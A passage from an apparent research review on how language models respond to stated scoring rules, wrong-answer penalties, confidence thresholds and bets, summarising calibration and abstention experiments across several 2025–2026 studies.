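The most direct test of a stated scoring rule comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They described patients to GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, to DeepSeek R1 and to the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and asked for the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes (including prediabetes), fever in children or colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases for each condition and asked about every case five times.

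An alternative prompt began with a notice that the estimates would be scored by mean squared error. It defined the loss as the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome, and asked for the model's best estimate. This rule is the Brier score, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. The notice included no promise of money and no consequence for a bad score, so it is a very mild payoff.

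The table gives two numbers for each model and condition, both in percentage points. The first is the standard deviation of the model's estimates under the ordinary prompt, which Yamin and colleagues use to measure how much estimates vary between runs. The second is the typical (root mean square) difference between an estimate made with the notice and one made without it.

| Condition | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
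|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 7.9 / 9.2 | 5.9 / 4.6 | 7.8 / 8.3 | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| Crying (colic) | 17.0 / 14.5 | 9.7 / 8.1 | 9.5 / 8.9 | 9.9 / 20.9 |
| Fever | 14.7 / 12.4 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 9.3 | 8.8 / 17.2 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 / 7.2 | 10.0 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 11.4 | 4.0 / 25.2 |
| Average | 11.0 / 10.8 | 8.9 / 7.0 | 9.1 / 9.5 | 9.7 / 21.8 |

The second number would be above zero even if the notice had no effect, because two independent runs of the same prompt typically differ by √2 (about 1.41) times the standard deviation of a single run. On average, that is about 16 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 13 for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and 14 for Llama. Only Llama's average difference is larger than this. Its clearest response was on diabetes, where the difference was 25 points and chance would produce about 6. On heart disease, the difference was 24 points,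 but this is barely more than chance would produce because Llama's estimates varied so much between runs.

In seven of the sixteen combinations, the difference between the prompts is smaller than the standard deviation for the ordinary prompt alone, which should not happen if the runs are independent. The standard deviation may include something besides variation between runs of the same case. Small differences in the table are therefore unsafe to interpret, though Llama's results on diabetes, colic and fever are large enough to stand out.

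The results do not show whether the notice improved Llama's estimates, because a 20-point change counts the same whether it is towards the truth or away from it. Yamin and colleagues knew which patients had each condition and could have compared Brier scores under the two prompts, but they do not report doing so. They were interested in stability, and they treat a large difference as a fault because a model with a settled estimate for a patient should give the same probability however the question is framed.

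It is also unclear why the other models did not respond. They may already report their honest estimates, which a rule that rewards honesty gives them no reason to change, or they may be unaffected by the notice. Testing a different rule would help distinguish these explanations. The paper's appendix includes a notice that estimates will be scored by their absolute difference from the outcome, but gives no results for it. Extreme reports score best under that rule, so a model that adjusted its estimates to maximize its score would move to 0% or 100% under it but not change its estimates under squared error. A model that treated both notices as requests to be careful would respond to them in about the same way.

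### What a decision adds to a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the stated probability contains all of the model's information about a patient. In separate conversations, they asked each model whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would decide if it had to. Each model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

A model might give two groups of patients a 40% chance of heart disease but diagnose the disease only in the first group. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probabilities lacked. Yamin and colleagues found some such information for every combination of model and condition. To measure it, they trained a statistical model to predict who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision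 reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was too uncertain to rule out no reduction.

These models may have information that their stated probabilities leave out, but noise could explain part of the pattern. If a model's estimates for a patient vary from run to run, a decision made in a separate conversation acts as a second noisy measurement of the same judgment, and two such measurements usually predict better than one. A second stated probability might also have improved the predictions. Averaging the five estimates for each patient before adding the decision would remove most of the noise and show how much information the decision still adds.

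This analysis used the ordinary prompt, so it does not show whether stating a scoring rule makes a model's written estimate reflect more of what the model knows. The same method could test this. If stating the rule has that effect, the model's decisions should add less information to estimates made with the rule stated than to estimates made without it.

### Playing for points and seeing the score

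People may understand a scoring rule less well from reading it than from losing points under it. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play a game before the real test. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered a question with four options and stated its confidence, from 25% (a pure guess) to 99%. It could not abstain. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions, and models often answer them confidently but wrongly.

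The score was a version of the logarithmic rule, which is proper. A model that states a confidence of c earns 30 × log₂(4c) points for a correct answer and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) for a wrong one, so stating 25% earns nothing either way. At 90% confidence, the model gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains only 60 and loses 187. A model that is right 65% of the time averages about 15 points per question if it always states 65%, about 5 if it always states 90%, and about −27 if it always states 99%.

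After the game, Fang and colleagues put a record of all 50 rounds at the top of each test question. For each round, it listed the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, followed by a running verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." They then told the model to study this feedback, adjust its confidence if it had been too high or too low, and think step by step.

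Fang and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) on three sets of questions (MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge set TriviaQA and the school mathematics set GSM8K). The full method reduced the average expected calibration error by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. They also tested the game record and the step-by-step instruction separately.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
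|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction to reason, which doesn't involve scores. On GSM8K, this instruction raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 85.1% and reduced its calibration error from 0.833 to 0.133. These figures imply that the model's average confidence was above 95% both with and without the instruction, so its calibration improved because its accuracy rose closer to its already high confidence.

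The game record lowered the calibration error by about 0.03 when used alone and by about 0.04 when added to the step-by-step instruction. The second improvement appeared in all four models. However, adding the record made the models slightly worse at giving their correct answers more confidence than their wrong ones. The average on the usual measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.692 to 0.677. The record seems to have lowered confidence in general more than it helped the models tell which answers to doubt.

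### The rule or the feedback

The record could have helped because the scoring rule gave the model a reason to be honest, or because the feedback showed the model that it was overconfident. Fang and colleagues did not test a prompt that stated the rule without any results. But they repeated the game under a second rule, and the outcome suggests that the feedback was the reason.

Under the second rule, an answer given with confidence c earns c − 0.25 if it is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. This gives the same incentives as paying by absolute distance from the outcome, so the rule is not strictly proper, although Fang and colleagues call it that. To maximize expected points, a player should state 99% when an answer is more likely right than wrong and 25% when it is more likely wrong. If models had learned from the game how to earn points, this version should have made their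 stated confidence more extreme and probably worse calibrated.

Fang and colleagues compared the proper and improper scoring rules using Llama and Gemma on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The average calibration error was only 0.011 higher after the game with the improper rule, well within the variation between repeated experiments. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, a record of the improper game still gave better calibration than the step-by-step instruction alone. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the error was 0.403 with the instruction alone, 0.356 with a record of the improper game and 0.329 with a record of the proper one.

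The scores therefore probably mattered little. Both records also marked which of the model's answers were wrong, and included a plain statement of whether it was overconfident and a request to adjust. A model could follow that advice without understanding the scoring. Ten rounds of the game worked about as well as fifty, and slightly better for Llama on GSM8K, as one might expect if the main message was to be less confident.

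Feedback of this kind can mislead when the new questions are easier than the old ones. With a plain question, gpt-oss-20B had a calibration error of only 0.011 on GSM8K. Adding the game record alone raised the error to 0.049, even though accuracy rose slightly. Poor results on trick questions about common misconceptions are a weak guide to how accurate a model will be at arithmetic.

Three more versions of the prompt would separate the possible causes. One would state the logarithmic rule without any history. Another would show the history of right and wrong answers without scores or verdicts. The third would contain an invented history in which the model had been underconfident. If the model's confidence rises after the invented history, it is responding to the feedback's content. If its confidence falls, any mention of past mistakes may be enough to make it cautious.

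### When the score is applied

When developers train a model on a scoring rule, the formula matters a great deal. Damani and colleagues' model became far better calibrated when they added the Brier score to its training reward. By contrast, the two rules in the game, which reward opposite kinds of confidence, produced almost the same calibration. The models and questions differed, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable, but the contrast has a clear reason. Training adjusts the model whether or not it can explain the formula. The game's software also computed real scores, but the model received them only as text, so any effect depended on how the model responded to them.

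A model trained on the Brier score might also respond more strongly to being told that its answers will be scored by squared error. Giving Yamin and colleagues' two prompts to a model before and after such training would test this.

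## Penalties for wrong answers and stated confidence thresholds

The models in Fang and colleagues' quiz could state low confidence but had to answer every question. If a prompt allows abstention and deducts points for wrong answers, the model has to decide whether to answer. The best decision depends on how likely its answer is to be correct, so these prompts can test whether a model acts on the confidence it states.

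### When answering pays

Suppose someone asks a model in what year a bridge opened. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold. Below the threshold the model should abstain.

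| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 91% | −1.2 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.2 |

The threshold rises steeply while the penalty is small and then levels off. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 raises it by only 8 percentage points, so a model that is 80% confident should make the same decision at both penalties, although the wrong decision leads to a larger loss at 100.

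A prompt can also offer r points for abstaining, which changes the threshold to (L + r)/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 with no credit for abstaining gives a threshold of 75%, and so does a penalty of 1 with half a point of credit. Someone maximizing expected points would therefore answer at the same confidence under both schemes. Someone who dislikes risk would want to be more than 75% sure under either, because abstaining gives a guaranteed score.

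The penalty should affect only whether the model answers. It doesn't change what year the bridge opened or how much the model knows about it, so a truthful model should state the same confidence whatever the penalty. Following the threshold doesn't guarantee a good score. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, following the threshold means answering when the penalty is 3, and it will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

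### Writing the threshold into the prompt

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for "I don't know". The researchers argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because developers optimize them for such tests.

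The preprint proposes adding a confidence threshold to the instructions of existing tests. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 points for 75%, but a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.) Some school examinations have long worked in a similar way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

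Kalai and colleagues think it is important for the prompt to state the threshold. If each test had a hidden penalty, a model that rarely answers when unsure would score best on some tests, and a model that answers more readily would score best on others. With the threshold stated, one model could in principle score best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

In a 2026 article, the same group worded the rule as credit for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes this version, in which an abstention earns t points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering earns p points on average, so it is again better than abstaining when p exceeds t. Each score under the credit wording equals t plus (1 − t) times the score under the penalty wording, so the choice with the higher average score is the same under both. Any difference in how a risk-neutral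 model responds to the two must therefore come from the wording.

### Large penalties, few abstentions

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stated penalties for wrong answers in an experiment called RiskEval. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%. Ten models, all from 2025, answered questions from GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions.

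As the penalty rose, the models' accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. Confidence should stay flat, for the reason given above, but abstention also barely changed when it should have risen. On HLE, where the models were usually wrong, a payoff-maximizer with reasonable confidence estimates would have abstained on most questions once the penalty reached 10, but the models still answered nearly all of them. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

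Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). The table shows the results on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, so a model that got everything wrong would score about −1 and one that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the threshold | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied outside the model |
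|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
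| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | −0.86 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold outside the model raised the score by 0.54 on average, and by at least 0.31 for every model. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer. All ten models still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Their confidence was much too high, with expected calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its low stated confidence kept most of its answers below the threshold.

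Overconfidence also explains flat abstention rates better for some models than for others. A model that is 94% sure of an answer should give it until the penalty reaches about 16 points. Qwen3-Next stated 94% confidence on average, so given that confidence, many of its answers were reasonable at a penalty of 10. DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode failed more clearly. Its stated confidence averaged 76% when the threshold was 91% or more, and its decisions matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time.

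### Naming the abstention reply

When a prompt with a threshold does make a model abstain more, the cause may be the prompt's permission to abstain rather than the threshold. Moon separated these two influences in small open models. The main set was 12 checkpoints (saved versions) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the later training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

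The checkpoints answered 500 short factual questions under the credit wording, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. In one version, the prompt ended with an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

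| Abstention rate | No extra line, threshold 50% | No extra line, threshold 90% | Extra line, threshold 50% | Extra line, threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
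| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The average stayed flat with the extra line, but this is weak evidence by itself because a rate of 93% could not rise much. Abstention could have risen much more in the last three models in the table, but it rose by at most about 3 points.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 75%, stating the rule as a penalty gave an abstention rate of 24%, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply to a few words gave 9%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without stating a threshold gave 55%. An experimenter who tried only one of these wordings could conclude that small models are reckless or that they are very cautious, depending on the wording.

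### Two checks on whether a model uses the threshold

An abstention rate cannot show whether a model is following the rule, because nobody knows the model's own probability for each answer. Moon's monotonicity check does not require knowing that probability. If a model following the rule declines a question at a 50% threshold, it must think its answer is less than 50% likely to be correct, so it should also decline at 75% and 90%. Declining at a low threshold and answering the same question at a higher one is inconsistent with the rule for any fixed belief, even a badly calibrated one.

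Moon ran the check without the extra line, at five thresholds from 50% to 99%. On average, the checkpoints broke the pattern on 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have shifted the model's belief. With the extra line, reversals were much rarer, but a model that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to reverse itself. Passing the check is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model follows the rule.

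In the other check, Moon supplied the missing probability by showing each checkpoint its own earlier answer and telling it the probability that the answer was correct. Moon then added the threshold rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. If the stated probability is 95%, it should answer in both cases. Moon measured how far the preference for answering moved when the rule requires a change, and subtracted how far it moved when the rule does not. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

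The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, because a model whose choices shifted gradually around the right point would also score well below 1, though it might still score about 0.2. The prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, so not knowing that probability can't fully explain the failure. This conclusion is less certain for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead. When the prompt left out the question and answer and posed only the abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18.

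Two larger models, Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31), scored better when the prompt gave them the probability to compare with the threshold. But when they had to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, both barely changed how often they abstained as the threshold rose.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the models, using a different confidence measure from RiskEval's. Each model judged whether its own answer was true or false, and Moon recalibrated the probability it gave to "true" on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method gave answers to 46% of the questions, while the models answered 7% when they decided for themselves with the extra line. The method earned 0.592 points per question, compared with 0.525 for the models' own decisions and 0.5 for always abstaining. At 75% there was no clear difference.

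The recalibration did not always transfer to other questions. When Moon calibrated the method on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA at a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than always abstaining. With an external threshold, a stricter rule never produces more answers, but the score still depends on how good the confidence estimates are.

### Larger models that partly respond

In several experiments, a higher threshold or penalty made some models abstain more. Moon describes a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their score. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In the 2026 article by Kalai's group, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and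 90% all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such a partial response in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The prompt told the model to choose an answer and silently rate the probability that it was correct. If the rating was above a stated threshold, the model was to give the number of its answer. Otherwise, it was to reply "5", the option to consult an all-knowing model. The threshold ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

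To see what drove the decisions, Kumaran and colleagues first measured each model's confidence in a version of the test without abstention, using the probabilities the model assigned to the four options. In GPT-4o, this confidence and the stated threshold had about equally strong effects on whether the model abstained. GPT-4o therefore used both, as the rule requires, but combined them badly. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, instead of at 80% as the rule requires. It also switched gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. By the fitted curve, raising the threshold another 40 points would increase the chance of abstaining only from 50% to about 78%.

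GPT-4o was too cautious when the threshold was low. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered every question at that threshold.

Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the thresholds in the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate (100%) for their main experiment. Because they selected the prompt for this high rate, Gemma's results show that it can respond to the threshold under a suitable wording, but not that it usually does.

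The same work provides evidence that a model's internal confidence affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues identified a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. In a version of the test without a stated threshold, they added or subtracted this pattern as the model ran. Abstention fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence and rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence. So even a model that doesn't respond to a stated threshold can abstain based on its confidence, using a threshold of its own.

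Stating a payoff can also help as part of a longer prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a request for the model's confidence, announced payoffs for answering and abstaining, and guidance that stressed truthfulness and humility. Across several models, this reduced the share of false answers among those given. The researchers also had the models give a best guess after each abstention, and found that the models had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong. Results for the full combination don't isolate the effect of the payoffs, because an appeal to humility might make a model more careful without them.

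Moon adds that in Zong and colleagues' experiments, the reward for abstaining had a much stronger effect than the penalty for errors. A model that maximized its payoff would respond only to the threshold that the two produce together. Zong and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with Moon's own result, since under the credit wording the threshold is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward at all, not to how large the reward is. If so, the reward works as a hint that abstaining is acceptable.

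### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Moon gave the four released small models questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, to compare them with the four leading models that Kalai's group had tested under the same credit wording. The leading models abstained more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, but none of the small models did so detectably. This is good evidence that more capable models respond more. Size alone is not enough, however, since the 32-billion-parameter models in Moon's tests responded no more than many smaller ones, and RiskEval found almost no response in far more capable models.

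The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the flat results in RiskEval. A model told only that the penalty is 10 points has to work out that the threshold is 91%. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly and listed the steps for applying it. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also did better when the prompt broke the decision into steps. In Kumaran and colleagues' prompt, abstaining also meant requesting expert help, which a model trained to be helpful may choose more readily than leaving a question unanswered.

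The question formats also differed. With multiple choice, abstaining can be a numbered option, as easy to write as any answer. The small models in Moon's tests had to write their own answers, and without the extra line they rarely abstained explicitly. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all the replies counted as abstentions gave no answer but did not openly decline in their first sentence. Overconfidence is a further complication on HLE, where the models' stated confidence was high enough to justify some of their answers even at high penalties.

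These explanations rest on comparisons between experiments that differ in several ways at once. A direct test would give the same questions to small and leading models, once with only the penalty stated and once with the threshold stated too, and would offer abstention both as a numbered option and as a free reply. It should include the monotonicity check, because a prompt can easily make a model abstain more without making it follow the rule.

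### Training a model to follow the threshold

If a stated threshold has little effect on a model, its developers can train the model to follow one. The obvious method is to state a different threshold in each training prompt and include the matching penalty for wrong answers in the training reward. A group led by Wu tried a version of this, but the trained model gave wrong answers about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated.

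*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to the way the training procedure rescales rewards. The model writes several replies to the same question, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of the replies are correct and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. Rescaling turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no additional effect. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

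He and colleagues left out the division. This preserved the difference between thresholds, but the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few very large penalties can dominate training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold t by a positive factor that shrinks as t rises, which does not change which choice is better. They began training without this scaling and phased it in gradually. By the end, a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, so at a threshold of 90% the rewards were 0.1 and −0.9.

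They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical and half requiring facts from several paragraphs. On eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the earlier method, or with a fixed penalty, hardly changed.

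This is a clear response to the number in the prompt, and a much larger one than prompting alone produced in the small models that Moon tested. It is still incomplete, because He and colleagues wanted accuracy among answered questions to be at least as high as the stated threshold, and an average of 81% is nine points below a threshold of 90%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. They ran four versions of the training three times each. One version was a control in which the threshold in the prompt varied but the reward did not. None of the changes they compared brought a consistent improvement.

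They trained on far fewer questions, 504 per run compared with 30,000. They also used rewards of 1 − t and −t from the beginning, which He and colleagues found can make it harder for a model to learn when to abstain. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

Terven and colleagues did better by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate copy to judge its answers. The system showed an answer only if the judge's recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, it answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the original model's own confidence answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the judge still did better than the confidence-based filter but scored below always abstaining. As in Moon's tests, a filter that worked on one set of questions did not reliably work on another.

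Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, using confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but 17% at the more lenient 30% threshold, which it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds instead of two largely corrected this reversal, and the model then answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

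A request unrelated to confidence also disrupted both versions. When Moon kept a 75% threshold in the prompt but added a request to keep the reply to a few words, each version answered about 93% of the questions.

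## What models stake when asked to bet

A model that answers a question when wrong answers lose points is betting that it is right. A prompt can also offer a bet on any other event, and the model's decision gives some evidence of the probability it assigns to that event. Psychologists use such bets to measure people's confidence, partly because a bet has consequences and a rating usually has none. For a language model, both are only text, so there is no reason to assume that the bet is the better measure of its confidence.

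### The probability a bet implies

Suppose a bet wins g points if the bridge reopens by March and loses 1 point if it stays closed. If the probability of reopening is p, the expected payoff is pg − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(1 + g). A single decision only bounds the model's probability. A model that accepts the bet at g = 4 should assign reopening a probability of at least 20%, but that probability could be as high as 95% or more. Several bets narrow the range, so a model that accepts at g = 9 and declines at g = 4 should assign a probability between 10% and 20%.

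These cut-offs assume the bettor wants the most points on average. A bettor who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should accept only when p is greater than 2/(2 + g).

| Gain if the event happens, against a loss of 1 | Cut-off for the most points on average | Cut-off if losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |

A model that states 30% and declines a gain of 4 could therefore be consistent but loss averse. Models seem less loss averse than people. In Marks and Vollberg's gambling experiment, the fitted weight on losses was between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight on gains, compared with a standard estimate of 2.25 for people. But when a gamble and a sure amount were worth the same on average, most models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. So a refusal close to the cut-off is weak evidence that the model's probability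 is below it.

### One decision in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder asked their nine models sixteen questions about each case, including all four of these bets. They also wrote two other prompts to match each bet. For the bet with a gain of 4, they told the model in one prompt to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20%. In the other, they told it that missing a sick patient would be four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Under all three wordings, someone maximizing the average payoff would switch from no to yes when the probability reached 20%.

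For each wording, Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's threshold, the degree of belief at which it was equally likely to say yes or no. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the models they illustrate, had thresholds closest to the instructed cut-offs, and they varied little with the wording. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for accepting a bet than for the equivalent decision described in other terms. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this. The prompt also asked whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, and a model trained to give careful advice may be reluctant to recommend gambling.

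Even in the weaker models, decisions under all three wordings varied with the same inferred belief. A model's bets can therefore rank cases by likelihood roughly correctly even if the odds it accepts imply the wrong probabilities.

The four bets all have cut-offs at or below one third, so a consistent model would accept every one of them whether it considered the event 40% or 95% likely. The prompt that asked for a probability did not mention a bet, so the experiment does not test whether having a bet on an event changes the probability a model states for it.

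### Betting against a market price

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between bets and probabilities. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models. Each model had $100 of imaginary money to bet at a stated market price. One prompt told the model to maximize its average winnings, and another told it to maximize the logarithm of its wealth, which calls for smaller bets that grow with its advantage over the market.

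As a first check, the models bet on a fair coin when the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount, while Gemma 2 9B bet on the wrong side twice.

The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The models gave their probabilities in separate conversations that did not mention the market. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs in most cases.

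Some of these mismatches may arise because the right bet depends on the market price as well as the model's probability. A model that considers an event 60% likely should bet against it if the market price is 80%, because the bet on "yes" is overpriced. A model that bets on the more likely outcome regardless of price will look inconsistent. A small change in the model's probability can also reverse the right bet when that probability is close to the price. At a price of 45%, a model maximizing its average winnings should bet $100 on "yes" if its probability is 46%, but $100 on "no" if it is 44%.

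Random variation cannot be the whole explanation, because the direction of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9. The bets depended on something stable, but it need not have been a belief about the event. The betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a worked example at the question's own market price. The example supposes that the model's probability is ten points higher than the market's, and concludes that it should bet on "yes". A model that leaned on examples of this kind would bet on "yes" again and again, whatever probability it had stated elsewhere. (The prompt for the coin toss also contains an error. It recommends a bet of $13.30 on "no" where the formula gives $40.)

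Two further experiments did not use market prices. In one, models could answer a trivia question themselves or call a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. As a consistent model's confidence rises, it should search less and keep its answer more often. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, on which 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship. When users challenged the answers, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Use of the search tool was generally only moderately consistent with confidence, and for some small models it was almost unrelated.

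Calibration correlated only weakly with consistency, averaging 0.17 across the experiments, though with seven models this is a loose estimate. Asking the small models to state their confidence at the end of their first answer made their responses to a later challenge more consistent, by 0.19 on one of the two measures, perhaps because the stated number gave them something to act on.

These results probably differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because their strongest models were newer, and partly because accepting or declining a simple bet is easier than choosing a side and an amount at a market price.

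### A million imaginary coins

The size of a bet could carry more information than a yes-or-no prediction. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this by having Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The three predictors saw the questions in four rounds of 25, with a short description of each of the six models, and learned the results after every round.

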